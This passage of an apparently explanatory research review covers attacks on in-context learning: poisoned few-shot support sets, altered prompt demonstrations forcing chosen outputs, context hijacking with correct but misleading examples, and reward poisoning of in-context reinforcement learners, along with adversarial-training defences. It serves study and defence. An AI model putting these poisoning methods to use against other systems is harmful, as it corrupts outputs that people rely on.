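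The argument also fails without a norm bound. If the attacker can replace one of the biologist's five fox photographs with any picture, that picture's features may lie anywhere, and a single extreme value can move an average by any distance. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, a 2021 paper on defending support sets, noted that there was little research on poisoning them. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* links the vulnerability to the scarcity of data in few-shot learning, which gives each example a large influence.

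### Changed demonstrations in a prompt

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2025) removed the norm bound in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. Their attacker can change only k demonstrations but can give those any values. The attacker tries to make the transformer output a chosen number for a given query, which is a more specific aim than causing errors.

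Anwar and colleagues study tasks in which the label is a linear function of 20 features, y = w·x, with a new random w for each task. The prompt contains 40 demonstrations and a query. They prove that an attacker can force any output from a transformer with one layer of linear attention by replacing a single demonstration. The attacker can keep either the input or the label of the replacement typical of the genuine data and manipulate only the other.

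Like the one-layer model in Kumano's theory, this transformer takes the inner product of the query with the average of the demonstrations, each multiplied by its label. If one of the 40 demonstrations has an inner product of 4 with the query, raising its label by 80 raises the prediction by 80 × 4/40 = 8, apart from a constant factor. Genuine labels in these tasks have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a person would notice the altered label at once, but the one-layer transformer has no way to discard it.

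Anwar and colleagues then tested eight-layer transformers that had the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, but were trained only on these regression tasks. Changing the input of one demonstration still brought the output close to the attacker's target. Attacks that changed only labels generally had to alter several demonstrations.

Adversarial training reduced this vulnerability considerably. For each training prompt, the researchers ran a five-step gradient attack on one or three demonstrations and trained the transformer to give the correct answer anyway. They trained one group of models with attacks for all 500,000 steps. A second group, trained for 500,000 ordinary steps and then 100,000 with attacks, was about as robust, so a developer could add this protection to an existing model.

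Models trained against attacks that changed three demonstrations also resisted attacks that changed seven, especially when the training attacks changed the inputs. However, training against changed labels gave only modest protection against changed inputs, and vice versa. Clean accuracy fell moderately after training on changed labels and very slightly after training on changed inputs.

Longer prompts reduced the harm from a fixed number of changed demonstrations, but not from a fixed proportion. If an attacker controls a tenth of the source of the demonstrations, adding more from that source therefore changes the attack's effect little. Anwar and colleagues caution that their results, which come from linear regression, may not hold for harder problems.

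### Misleading demonstrations that are correct

Removing false or extreme demonstrations would not stop every attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, study prompts in which every added example is true. They asked GPT-2 models for the tennis player Rafael Nadal's best sport after repeated statements that he is not good at basketball. The 12-layer model changed its answer from tennis to basketball after two repetitions, the 24-layer model after eight, and the 36-layer model after eleven. Deeper models also took more repetitions to change their answers on average across four types of question.

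Their theory uses linear transformers and tasks with two classes. The attacker takes the query, moves it just across the true boundary between the classes, labels the result correctly, and fills the prompt with copies of it. The budget limits the number of copies, and their labels must be correct, but no norm bound applies.

A small calculation shows why correctly labelled examples can mislead a model. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0), which the model already knows from pretraining. The query (0.2, 1) has a score of 0.2 and belongs to class +1. The misleading example is (0, 1) with the label −1, although its first feature must be slightly below 0 for that label to be correct. If the model learns from its prompt by one gradient step on the squared error, with a step size of 0.05, each copy of the example lowers the second weight by 0.05. The query's score falls by the same amount, so five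 copies make it negative. The copies contain almost no information about the first feature, which alone decides the class, but they have the same second feature as the query.

Li and colleagues treat a transformer with L layers as performing L such steps, with the best step sizes and starting point for clean prompts. They prove that deeper models are more robust, without any adversarial training, because more and finer steps are less affected by the misleading copies.

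Anwar and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from adding layers. The two results are compatible because the attackers differ. Li's attacker uses the same correct example against every model, whereas Anwar's computes arbitrary values to attack the particular transformer. Li's models can also balance the prompt against prior knowledge of the likely weights, while in Anwar's tasks the weights average zero and the prompt is the only source of information. The GPT-2 models with more layers are also larger in other respects, so the counts of repetitions do not isolate the effect of depth.

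### Training on corrupted rewards

A transformer can also learn in context how to act. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) reads a record of its past actions and the resulting rewards, then chooses the next action. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović trained DPT to withstand false rewards in that record (*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, 2025; ICML 2026).

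Their main test is a choice among five options, repeated 500 times. Each option has an unknown average reward between 0 and 1. In a random 40% of rounds, the agent sees a reward that the attacker has shifted by an amount specific to the option. The size limit is soft, and the attacker incurs a penalty if the five shifts, taken as a vector, have an ℓ2 length above 3. This limit allows a shift of about 1.3 on every option, which is more than the whole range of average rewards.

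The adversarially trained version, AT-DPT, used 200 training tasks, each with its own attacker. The attackers learned to lower the agent's true reward, while the agent learned to identify the best option from the corrupted record. This method requires knowing the best option for every training task.

The table shows regret, the total true reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167. Thompson sampling is a standard algorithm for such problems, and crUCB is one that statisticians designed for corrupted rewards.

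| Method | No attack | Random shifts | Attacker trained against the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| crUCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

AT-DPT has by far the lowest regret in the last column, though its regret is slightly higher without an attack. Random shifts raised its regret to 38.7, so the 24.2 under the trained attacker cannot be its worst case. This may be partly because the researchers tested it with attackers trained against another copy of AT-DPT. Even 38.7 is well below the other methods' regret under trained attackers.

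A stronger attacker, itself a transformer that takes the agent's earlier actions into account, raised AT-DPT's regret to 88.1. A version trained against this type of attacker had a regret of 37.1 under such an attack, but 21.3 without any attack, compared with 13.8 for the version trained on simple attackers. Training on simple attackers therefore did not protect against an attacker with a new ability, whereas in Anwar's experiments protection had extended to a larger number of changed demonstrations of the same kind.

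### Corrupted context as a defence

Djilani and colleagues gave tabular models attacked demonstrations to protect them against attacked queries. The method assumes that nobody has tampered with the labelled rows. It splits those rows into five parts and attacks one part at a time, with the other four as the prompt, for up to 20 rounds. Each new perturbation starts from the clean row, so changes do not build up beyond the budget.

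TabPFNv2's robust accuracy also rose on datasets other than the credit data, from 25.2% to 69.4% on one of legitimate and phishing web addresses and from 30.8% to 51.5% on one of intensive-care patients. Accuracy on clean rows hardly changed. But the result depended heavily on the attack used to build the context. When Djilani and colleagues built it using only gradient steps, robust accuracy on the web addresses was 94.7% against the same gradient attack but 25.9% against the full attack, which adds a search that needs no gradients.

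They suggest that the method might also help against poisoned context but leave that to future work. Djilani and colleagues cite a study by Yu et al., which found that retrieving demonstrations for each query can make a model more robust to perturbed queries but more vulnerable to attacks on the demonstrations.
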